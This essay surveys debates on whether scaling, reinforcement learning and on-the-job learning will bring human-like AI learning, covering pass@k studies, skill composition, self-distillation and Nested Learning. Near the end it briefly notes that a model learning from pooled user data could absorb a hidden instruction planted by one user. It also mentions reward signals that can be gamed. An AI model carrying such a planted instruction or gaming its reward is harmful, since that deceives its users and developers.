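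So the formula rules out size as the main explanation if it still holds far beyond the models used to fit it and if people learn in roughly the way it describes, but neither is certain. It also predicts error on the next token, and a small drop in that error might come with a large improvement in how quickly a model learns new tasks. The calculation is a strong argument against expecting human-like learning from enlarging today's models, but it doesn't show what a different training method would achieve.

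Network size may matter more in self-driving cars. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses, so some of the extra driving data may be compensating for a small network.

### Evolution and eyesight

People may also need less data because they start with relevant knowledge. The post describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who removed familiar cues from a simple platform game. For example, they drew objects as plain blocks and disguised which surfaces a player could stand on. When they hid the main visual cues all at once, people took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under two. Much of what looks like fast learning in such games is knowledge players already have about ladders, spikes and keys.

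Sutskever thought evolution had given people much of the knowledge they use for vision, hearing and movement. He believed that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming, he argued, didn't exist until recently, so if people learn even these quickly and reliably, they probably have "better machine learning, period", rather than a complicated stock of inherited knowledge.

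That is a good argument against inherited knowledge of mathematics, but a weaker one against inherited knowledge that mathematics might draw on, such as a sense of quantity or of cause and effect. It also does not rule out a role for evolution, since the better learning method would itself have evolved.

Patel answered the evolutionary explanation by arguing that the genome is too small. He gave its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, compared with terabytes for a frontier model. It is actually even smaller, about 0.75 gigabytes, since it has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each. The genome clearly can't hold a pretrained network, but a small amount of the right information can have a large effect. Morris and colleagues, for example, greatly improved a model's mathematics by training just 13 parameters. Patel accepted a similar idea, that evolution had probably found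 good settings and training objectives for the brain, but he thought the learning itself still happens within a lifetime.

He also replied that even if pretraining only makes up for evolution, that doesn't explain why teaching a model the next skill costs so much. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, whereas laboratories pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria, including specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files. However, this spending shows what companies find worth buying, which may be more than a model needs. The post describes cases where a trained model needs very little, such as picking up a new notation from one example, or using an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. This in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so a model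 can grasp something quickly and still be slow to acquire it as a lasting, dependable skill.

Children also receive far more than words. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes send the brain about $2.4\times10^{15}$ bits by the age of 12, or 15 times the roughly $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits in a model's 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel estimated that all the senses together provide tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 16 bits a token, 100 billion tokens would be about 1,500 times smaller than the post's figure for vision alone. There is no agreed way to convert what the eye sees into tokens.

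The argument doesn't depend on the conversion. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher with an interest in neuroscience, replied under the post that people born blind miss nearly all of that data and are about as intelligent as anyone else. Patel made the same argument, as does the writer Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. This is the best evidence that the volume of sensory data doesn't explain why people learn efficiently. Gwern's essay also considers whether children learn faster because they can choose what to explore. In theory that could account for the entire gap, but the experiences children choose don't look especially informative.

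### Buying data efficiency with computation

Sutskever thought people learn more efficiently than models because of a principle that hasn't been discovered yet. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the ways to make models more efficient are already known, and that companies have had little reason to use them because new text was cheaper than the computation needed to learn more from old text. For example, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text.

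EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 Atari games was 1.29 times the human baseline, but it did very badly on some of them. On Private Eye, a game with few rewards, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a person. People beat every program in the comparison on nine of the 26 games. Most of those nine reward systematic exploration, where prior knowledge helps.

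Byrnes objected to counting only real games. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he thought that number would still matter even if AlphaZero could have played most of them "in its head". He also said no existing algorithm could spend 18 years roaming virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author conceded a few ideas were missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

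Both expect model-based learning of this kind to matter, and they disagree mainly about how much is left to invent. EfficientZero V2 is evidence that the gap can narrow, but only weak evidence that known methods would close it for language or office work, where nobody has built a rich enough simulated world.

The inefficiency may not matter much commercially. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, as Patel acknowledged, so it can train very inefficiently and still make money from common tasks. The inefficiency becomes a problem where data is scarce. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further and argues that for most tasks there is no record of anyone doing the work, only writing about it. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, referring to the website where programmers share code and to a round of venture funding. Better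 sample efficiency doesn't help when there are no samples, so unless someone collects the data, a model has to learn the skill by practicing something else.

### Many attempts by the untrained model

In April 2025, before any of the interviews, a group at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University asked whether RL gives a model abilities it lacked or only makes it use old ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL by a measure called pass@k: a problem counts as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt has a chance of

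$$1-(1-p)^k$$

of solving it within $k$ attempts.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts each gets. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

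Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly when they tested Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on six sets of maths problems. The RL-trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva set than its RL-trained version. In another training run, one-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

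A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. On the AIME exam, the base model solved almost every problem that the trained model solved.

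One cause may be that the model gets few attempts at each problem during training, only eight in the runs that compared algorithms. With eight attempts, a problem with a 2% pass rate has a 15% chance of being solved at least once. If every attempt fails, the problem contributes nothing to training, while easier problems keep changing the weights. Raising the number of attempts to 32 increases that chance to 48%, and doing so did improve pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

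These results support Sutskever's whimsical explanation better than anything he cited. But the models were small, and most of the RL was modest in scale. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the outcome, and suggested that longer interaction with an environment might. Reliability on the first attempt also matters a great deal in practice, because someone without an answer key can't pick the one correct solution out of 256.

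Greater reliability can amount to a new ability when a task is long. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and RL raises the success rate of each step from 60% to 95%. The chance of completing the task rises from about 1 in 27,000 to more than 1 in 3. Strictly speaking, RL has only made the model better at steps it could already do, but users would almost never have seen the base model complete the task.

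Yue and colleagues compared RL with distillation from a stronger model. A Qwen model trained on R1's written reasoning beat its base model however many attempts each was given, so it had learned new methods from R1. The comparison doesn't show how R1 learned them.

Two later comparisons found that RL-trained models kept their lead over their base versions, but neither allowed as many attempts as Yue and colleagues did. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed well ahead with up to 16 attempts, while the advantage of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage with up to 32 attempts on three years of AIME problems. In many of the cases where Yue and colleagues saw a base model overtake its RL-trained version, it took more than 32 attempts.

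### Combining skills

Another way to look for new abilities is to train a model on separate skills and test it on problems that combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) did this in mathematics and found the poor transfer that Sutskever described. After RL, models often scored above 69% on the individual skills but usually improved by only a few points on problems that combined two of them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different strategy from the one the models had practised.

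Models do much better when training includes some combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second, trained models on the pairs, and tested them on chains of three:

| Model size (parameters) | RL on ordinary problems | RL that included pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
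| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown to study what a model learns. The player gets several numbers and a target, and has to write a calculation that reaches the target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and produce calculations with structures absent from their training. But they learned some structures much later than others, and remained unreliable when the complicated part of the calculation was on the right.

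*Select and Improve* (2026) tested how much a model has to see before RL can teach it to combine skills. Its problems chain together small calculations, each using the previous result. All the models first learned the individual calculations by imitation, and some also saw examples that chained two calculations. RL on chains of three to five calculations then greatly improved the models that had seen the two-calculation examples, but did not improve the others. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with an earlier study, in which RL did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

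Apart from that disagreement, the results are fairly consistent. RL can extend a way of combining skills well beyond the training examples, so it does more than repeat old solutions. It is much less reliable at getting a model to combine the skills that way in the first place. Developers can often supply the first examples, but they have to know in advance which combinations will matter, which is close to the skill-by-skill preparation Patel complained about.

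### From checkable answers to open-ended work

Most work has no set of correct answers to check results against. In Asterisk's 2025 *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan whether training on games, code and other simulations might transfer to areas where data is harder to collect. He replied that such transfer was exactly the kind of thing to watch for.

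Yin and colleagues have since run a controlled test with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained each version on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, varying only the prompts and the type of reward. The reward came from either an automatic check of the answer or a reward model, which scores answers without being given the correct one.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
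| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Reinforcement learning on one task greatly improved performance on others, which suggests that it teaches more than what it rewards. Training on maths, with almost no programming in the prompts, raised the coding score by 24 points, and training on chat improved maths as much as training on maths did. Most of the improvement in maths came from fewer reasoning errors, not tidier formatting. Imitation did far worse with the same number of examples. A version trained to copy 5,000 conversations fell to 46.2% in maths and also got worse at conversation.

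But the transfer is lopsided. Training with automatic checks improved conversation much less than training with the reward model did, and more checkable data didn't help. Another group's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, still scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 prompts produced most of the improvement in maths and coding, whereas conversation kept improving with more prompts. That would make sense if RL was mainly bringing out maths that the model had already learned in pretraining.

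Another language model judged the conversations in the experiment by much the same standard as the reward model, which was whether people would prefer the answers. The version that did best had therefore trained on something close to the test, as Sutskever suspected of the industry at large. The study is good evidence that the type of reward limits transfer in small models, but it provides little evidence about long pieces of work, because a pleasing reply to a short question is very different from a good business plan.

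Writing has the same problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained without a reliable check on quality tend to produce fluent but poor text, and proposes training a reward that recognizes expert writing. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns tasks such as summarizing into a game. The software secretly makes one participant a spy, and the others earn reward for identifying the spy. Participants also earn more by attracting less suspicion. Since the software assigned the role, it can check every accusation exactly, but a model could get better at identifying the spy without writing better summaries.

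Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute models' uneven abilities to a lack of training signal about certain brain functions. These functions, such as judging one's own certainty or remembering particular events, shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behavior. If this is right, a model could still lack these abilities after training on many more examples of human work.

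*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) claims there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Its main evidence is a test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents did all the engineering for two research projects without help, but expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers they wrote. This supports the existence of a gap, though two papers are a very small sample. It can't show that the gap is growing, because that would take measurements from at least two different times.

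Other evidence is mixed. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders had accepted on the benchmark SWE-bench. So part of the gap lies within tasks that people call verifiable, because the check covers only some of what makes the work good. By contrast, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. It needed help once, after losing track of where it had stored some login details, which the researchers judged avoidable. Publishing an app is long and messy work, but Apple either accepts or rejects the app, so the task falls somewhere between a maths problem and a research paper. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models, which would show whether the gap is widening.

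## Whether models must learn on the job

A model that transfers its skills poorly could still become good at a job by learning from the work. In his essay of 26 June 2026, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel complained that current models don't learn this way. He estimated that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to serving customers, and he thought this did almost nothing to improve the model. He compared the model to a genius graduate student who is given more and more classroom case studies but never an internship.

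### Six months in the same office

Continual learning is a model's lasting improvement from experience it gains after its main training ends. Patel uses the term only for changes to the weights that come from using the model.

Suppose an insurance office hires a claims clerk in January and starts using a language model on the same day. Both already know how to use a spreadsheet. By July the clerk has learned facts that nobody outside the office knows, such as that one broker's claims need a second signature. She has also developed judgement, and can often tell from a photograph whether a storm really caused the damage to a roof. The model might learn the same things in several ways:

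| Method | What happens | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-context learning | The manager explains the signature rule, and the model follows it for the rest of the session | Nothing |
| Stored notes | The software saves the rule in a file and adds the file to later prompts | The note, with the weights unchanged |
| Periodic retraining | The developer releases a new model every few months, trained on data from many sources | Better general skills, but probably not this office's rule |
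| Continual learning in the weights | The office's own work changes the model | The rule, and possibly the judgement |

Karpathy compared a model's context to working memory and its weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. He told Patel that a model asked about a book gives a roughly correct answer, but does much better with the chapter in its prompt. He thought that sleep somehow distils a person's day into the brain, and that models have no equivalent. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said. He suggested that a model might go over what had happened, generate practice data from it and train a small adapter for each user.

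### Sutton's big world

Karpathy considered learning on the job one of several missing pieces, but Sutton made it central. He started from what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. People become useful at work by encountering their own part of the world, including their particular colleagues and clients. Sutton therefore argued that an agent has to learn during its ordinary operation, and that it has to get feedback there when it is wrong.

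An agent can learn from reward, which shows whether an action helped, and from whatever happens next, which it can compare with what it expected. If a clerk expects a roofer's invoice within a week and it takes three, she adjusts her expectations. Sutton told Patel that a language model can produce a prediction when asked but won't change when the prediction fails. Patel objected that models do notice mistakes and switch approach partway through a problem. Patel is right about what happens within a session, since a model told about the late invoice can allow for delays in the rest of the conversation. But this doesn't change the model's weights, where Sutton thinks such learning should happen.

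Sutton's ideal agent has four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model of what each action will cause. This model learns from everything the agent senses, which is Sutton's answer to Patel's worry that a reward carries too little information. The clerk can learn the signature rule by watching what happens to the broker's claims, so she doesn't have to work it out from a pass or fail.

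Sutton also argued that pretraining can't supply prior knowledge, because knowledge has to be about something the agent can check. This is the weakest part of his case. He accepted that once an agent has a goal, people can give it knowledge that it then tests against results, and a developer who adds a goal after pretraining seems to be doing just that. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, he has since credited language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

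Sutskever told Patel that the term "AGI" arose in reaction to narrow systems such as chess programs, and that pretraining reinforced the idea by making models better at nearly everything at once. People came to imagine a finished system that could do every job on release. Sutskever instead imagined one like an eager 15-year-old. At the insurance office, it would know little about claims at first and learn by trial and error.

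### Patel's dilemma, premise by premise

Set out in full, Patel's dilemma in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* is:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they won't.
2. If they will, training particular skills into them beforehand is pointless.
3. If they won't, general intelligence is not near.
4. So anyone who expects general intelligence soon should consider that training pointless.

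Patel used "general intelligence" to mean something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. The conclusion follows from the premises, so an optimist has to reject the second or third.

The second is false as stated, because teaching a common skill once can be far cheaper than having a model learn it in every office. Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated that a good imitation of Slack costs about $300,000, which is $3 per office when spread over 100,000 offices. More generally, if a skill costs $C$ to train in advance and $c$ to learn in each office, training in advance is cheaper when more than $C/c$ offices need the skill. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals. Even Sutton expected "a huge savings" from copying what one agent has learned into the next.

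Patel answers that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel thought it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task. The clerk's ability to spot roof damage may be such a skill.

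He is probably right at today's prices, but they could fall. If a model could collect the slides, ask the biologist to label some of them and fine-tune a copy of itself, a pipeline for one laboratory might be cheap. Training a skill into a model would then differ little in practice from having the model learn it on the job.

Amodei rejected the second premise for another reason. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, released in February 2026, he said that training environments are meant to make models generalize, not to cover every skill. He recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of text, generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from much more varied web pages and could continue patterns it had never seen. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly predict the next price. He expected RL to generalize better too as its tasks became more varied. If he is right,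 practising with Slack also helps a model learn whatever software the insurance office uses. The experiments on transfer partly support his view, since the gains carried over unevenly.

Patel strengthened the third premise in his June essay. He argued that RL works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Developers can arrange this for a software project, but not for a lawsuit or an election campaign, where the result takes months and nobody can replay the events. Cheaper training pipelines don't solve this, because the necessary experience comes only from doing the work. But the argument doesn't show that the experience has to change the weights, since a model might keep it in its context or notes.

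### Keeping it all in the prompt

Amodei thought that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He described in-context learning as a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job, and said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. A new programmer might take six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read it into its context. He said that users of Anthropic's Claude Code seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company.

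Patel replied that code is an unusually complete record of what a newcomer needs to know, and that few jobs have anything like it. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei expected a model to learn these by studying old interviews and past edits, reading online comments and questioning the staff. He gave about even odds that within one to three years a model could match an editor with six months' experience. In Patel's experience so far, models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and he could not help them improve over time as he could with an employee.

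The disagreement is partly about how much of a job people write down. A model could probably learn about the second signature from old claims files, and after reading thousands of them it might also learn which roof photographs led to disputes. The files wouldn't show that the broker disliked the letters the model sent in March, so the model has to remember that between sessions.

Six months of experience, or about a thousand hours of work, would come to 2 million words at Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour. That is about 2.7 million tokens, only a few times the million-token context that Amodei mentioned. But Patel put an hour of video at about a million tokens, so recording the clerk's screen for six months would produce about a billion.

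The difficulty is memory, because a model stores numbers for every token in its context so that it can refer back to that token. These numbers, called the key–value cache, take up 320 kilobytes per token in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The words alone would need about 850 gigabytes, six times as much as the model's weights, and the video would need 320 terabytes. Each office would need its own cache. Llama 3 is an old model, and Patel acknowledged that there are already several working ways to shrink the cache, but he thought it couldn't keep growing for as long as a model worked.

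Models also tend to get worse as their context fills up. Patel pointed out that context lengths grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. Amodei called long context an engineering problem, not a research one. He said one cause of the drop in performance is that a company may train a model on shorter contexts than it later offers to customers.

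The remaining option is to rely on notes, which Patel argued against with an analogy in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). A student who has never played the saxophone tries it, writes down what went wrong and passes the notes to another beginner, who does the same. However many students repeat this, no set of notes will let the next beginner play well on the first try.

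The analogy holds for learning the saxophone but fits office work less well. A language model already has a lot of skill when it starts a job, so it is closer to an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, who would find a page of notes about the arrangements very useful. Notes can state the signature rule in one line. They are less likely to capture the clerk's ability to spot roof damage or the biologist's judgement, though a file of labelled examples might help.

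Examples can also convey taste. Patel had described writing an essay with a model that made good suggestions only after he rewrote several paragraphs, then lost that understanding when the session ended. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz called this a "Skill Issue" on Patel's part and suggested giving the model a set of such examples at the start. That would probably help with style, although somebody has to choose the examples and keep them up to date. Patel still preferred to employ a person. He wrote in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his transcripts but couldn't learn his preferences over time.

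### Moving a lesson into the weights

On-policy self-distillation, the method Patel discussed at most length in June, relies on the fact that a model often does better with useful material in its prompt. It trains the model to do as well without the material. In the insurance office it might work like this:

1. Ask the model to write a letter to the broker, with no extra help. In this role it is the "student".
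2. Give the same model the same request together with a good letter from the files. In this role it is the "teacher".
3. Go through the student's letter token by token and compare the probabilities that student and teacher give to each possible next token.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. Repeat with other requests, then use the student without the old letters.

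"On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself, so the teacher corrects mistakes the student actually makes. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, showed that the method amounts to RL with a separate reward for every token. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the extra material and $y_t$ the token at position $t$, the reward is

$$r_t=\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,c)}{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)},$$

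where $\pi$ is the model's probability for that token and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Suppose the student gives the broker's preferred term a 10% chance and the teacher gives it 80%. Using the term earns ln 8, or about +2.1. A phrase that falls from 60% to 6% once the model has seen the old letter earns −2.3. GRPO would have given both the same credit, based on a single grade for the whole letter, whereas this method needs no grade at all.

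Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could learn facts that were new to it. They generated questions and answers from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
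| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Imitating the answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly beat the other ways of changing the weights. The last row is good evidence for Amodei's side, because looking facts up worked at least as well as learning them. The test was a best case for lookup, since the researchers always supplied the right article and a real search system sometimes wouldn't. Still, an office with good search may gain little from changing the weights to teach a model something like the signature rule.

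### What the model forgets

Training on a new task can damage skills a model already has, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton sees it as a clear sign that deep learning generalizes badly, though he told Sequoia Capital that it is "totally curable" using ideas from his continual backprop algorithm.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, software tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. With ordinary imitation, the model got worse at each skill once it started learning the next, but with self-distillation it kept the earlier skills while learning new ones. This is likely because the teacher is still the same model, so learning from its answers doesn't change the student much. By a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the teacher was 0.68 from the original model, while the model trained by imitation was 1.26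 away.

Self-distillation also preserved habits that were lost through imitation. The reasoning model Olmo initially scored 31.2% on medical questions. After it was trained to imitate data that contained no worked reasoning, it wrote shorter answers and scored 23.5%. With self-distillation, it scored 43.7% and still reasoned at length.

The results are promising, but the test was small. Three skills are far fewer than a clerk learns in six months, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledged that the model still lost some earlier abilities. Their method used about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and took about four times as long. The student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text…" when it had been given no text. The researchers suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens during training, which they called a heuristic fix.

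Larger models benefited more from self-distillation. It did worse than imitation at 3 billion parameters, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. The researchers attributed this to larger models' better in-context learning, which makes them better teachers. If the trend holds at larger sizes, the progress Amodei expects in in-context learning would also make the kind of learning Patel describes easier.

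Variants of the method differ mainly in what the teacher is given. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes teachers given the correct solution from those given feedback, such as error messages. *iSDFT* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher's prompt includes an instruction to be concise, and the student learns to reason more briefly without losing accuracy.

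The version with error messages comes closest to what Sutton wants, because the model acts, something happens and the weights change as a result. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this version on programming problems and found that it balanced learning the new task with keeping old abilities better than GRPO did. Training the model to imitate the teacher's successful answers taught it less and made it forget more than this version did.

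Patel proposed to go much further than Shenfeld and colleagues, who used expert demonstrations and listed learning from user conversations as future work. He imagined that by the end of 2027, a model might work alongside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, training would distil everything the model had learned that week into its weights. The teacher would be the same model with the whole week in its context. But a good week can still include wrong conclusions. If the model had wrongly decided that a broker was dishonest, the thumbs up could make that belief permanent.

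### Memory that changes as the model reads

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues tried building a model whose memory changes while it works. They compared today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the condition began but can't form new long-term memories. A standard model's context changes with every token, while its weights stay fixed after training. The researchers proposed blocks of weights that change at a range of speeds in between. Blocks that change often adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while blocks that change rarely retain it longer.

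Their model, Hope, combines these blocks with a fast memory that it rewrites as it reads. In the simplest version, the memory is a table of numbers, $M$, that should return a value $v_t$ when given a key $k_t$. For each token, the model updates it by

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\left(\alpha_t I-\eta_t k_tk_t^{\top}\right)-\eta_t\left(M_{t-1}k_t-v_t\right)k_t^{\top}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged. The first term fades the old memory, especially anything stored under a similar key. The second corrects the difference between what the memory returned and what it should have returned. The model itself sets how much to keep, $\alpha_t$, and how strongly to learn, $\eta_t$. The model is literally learning at test time, but its fast memory starts each new text from the same trained state. For the clerk's experience from January to be available in July, someone would have to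 save that memory or rely on the slower blocks.

Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) said in Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning*, that nested learning could reduce forgetting or even avoid it completely. For one test, the researchers gave Llama models blocks that update at different speeds and trained the models further on 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted text into categories that arrived in stages, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. They did better than the same Llama models using only their context and two established methods for continual learning.

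Tests of finding a detail in a long text revealed a cost. These are the results at 16,000 tokens:

| Detail to find | Standard transformer | Hope | Hope with ordinary attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passkey | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| A number | 94.2% | 78.2% | 94.4% |
| A line, among several similar ones | 61.4% | 14.8% | 60.8% |

Attention lets a transformer look back at every earlier token. Hope compresses what it has read, so it loses details that attention would keep. The version of Hope with attention restored roughly matched the transformer or beat it. This fits Karpathy's comparison with human memory, and suggests that an office model would need both kinds of memory, with judgement in its weights and exact policy numbers in context or files.

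### Rehearsal, or "dreaming"

Patel called his other proposal much more speculative. After a day's work, a model would build simulations of the situations it had faced, practise in them and train on what succeeded. It would need much less real experience, as EfficientZero does when learning Atari games. He imagined a "/dream" command that would use a lot of computation to do this, replacing the existing commands that summarize a long session.

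In the office, the model could practise explaining a rejected claim to a simulated broker. Making the broker realistic is the hard part, and Patel conceded that simulating the world is much harder than simulating Go. If the simulated broker accepts excuses that the real one wouldn't, the model will learn to make them. Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also make that output less varied. Karpathy sees this problem, called model collapse, as an obstacle to models learning as people do.

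### What companies had released

In June 2026 Patel named a product whose weights change through use. Cursor's Tab model suggests edits to a programmer's code and learns from which suggestions programmers accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns the same task from all its users. Patel had not seen a model learn different things for different users, because one person's sessions provide too little data for today's training methods.

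"Dreaming" had also appeared as the name of an upcoming feature in leaked source code for Claude Code. Patel guessed that the feature would have the model write notes to itself without changing its weights. In August he was still describing models that had to "just write Markdown files" (a simple text format) between sessions. The start-up Engram, by contrast, says on its website, "Our models are always training," a line the host quoted in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. As of that summer, a product that learned a rule for one office was probably storing it as text.

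Serving a separate model to each customer is expensive because companies run models efficiently by processing many requests together. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 at once. A large firm with its own version might generate that much traffic, but a version serving a single user could need over 100 times as much computation per request. Adapters would avoid much of this cost because many customers could share one main model.

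Getting the right information into a model's weights is much harder than finding room for it. At Ord's rough figure of 3 bits of new information per token, the clerk's 2.7 million tokens contain about 8 million bits. A 3-million-parameter adapter could hold about 12 million bits if it stored 4 bits per weight, as the small model did in Tan and colleagues' test.

Companies have a strong commercial reason to try to build models that learn on the job. Patel pointed out that a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's with almost no difficulty. Once a model has learned how an office works, switching would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience.

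Learning from customers would also make models harder to test. A developer can examine fixed weights before release, but a model that changes every day may no longer behave as it did in those tests. If it pools what it learns from all its users, one of them might plant a hidden instruction that affects the rest. Sutton described a similar danger to Patel, saying that an agent that sends out copies of itself to learn can "lose [its] mind" by absorbing what the copies bring back.

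## Whether new ideas now matter more than scale

Self-distillation and Hope's fast-changing memory are new ideas that nobody would have reached by making an existing model larger. Sutskever thinks the field now needs such ideas more than it needs larger training runs. In his interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tinkered with ideas and looked for interesting results. In his account, scaling laws and GPT-3 then began an age of scaling that lasted until about 2025, and next comes "the age of research again, just with big computers".

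He said companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment. A company that put more text and computation into a larger network knew it would get a better model, whereas a research project might produce nothing. He thought the word "scaling" had itself influenced people, because it described what to do.

The periods overlap more than their names suggest. OpenAI invented the recipe behind o1 in the middle of the age of scaling, then scaled it up. _AGI, ASI, A*I_, a blog post that collects AI leaders' views, asks where the field would be if people had decided three years earlier that they needed nothing beyond what they already had. Sutskever acknowledged that companies had moved from scaling pretraining to scaling RL, but said he "wouldn't even call it scaling" and would ask whether it was the most productive use of the computers. By that standard, almost any improvement in method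 counts as research, even one meant to make a larger training run work.

The dates matter less than the claims he based them on. He said that the text available for training is running out, that a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything, that there are more companies than ideas, and that researchers can show that a good idea works with a small number of computers.

### How far the text goes

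The supply of text is finite, but it matters how soon that limits training. Developers get the most from extra pretraining compute by increasing model size and the amount of text at about the same rate, so a hundred times more compute calls for about ten times more text. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as having four times as much text, so it would support about 16 times more compute. To go further, a company needs new text, text written by models, or a way to learn more from each token, and finding such a way is the kind of work Sutskever calls research.

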